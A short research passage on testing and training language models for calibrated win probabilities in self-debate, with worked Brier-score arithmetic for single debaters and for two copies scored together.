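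A direct test would run Prasad and Nguyen's informed self-debate with the same model before and after each kind of training. The average rating should stay at 50 after every speech. Ratings should also separate future winners from losers better as the debate goes on, which would not happen if the model had merely learned to repeat 50.

Researchers could also train on debates directly, but the Brier score of a single debater would be a weak signal. In an even contest, saying 57% instead of 50% raises the score by only 0.0049 on average, while the score for a 57% forecast differs by 0.14 depending on whether the debater wins or loses. It would take roughly 800 independent debates for the average increase to reach twice its standard error.

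Scoring the two copies on their combined squared error would remove that luck. If both say 57%, one wins and the other loses, so the total is always 0.43² + 0.57² = 0.51, compared with 0.50 if both say 50%. The excess is small, but it appears in every debate, whichever side the judge prefers. The copies could still do better than 50% each by weighing the speeches. If the eventual winner said 70% and the loser 30%, the total would be 0.18. The reward for telling the winner from the loser would depend on the verdict, so the training would also need a more reliable judge than the AI panel that Prasad and Nguyen tried.
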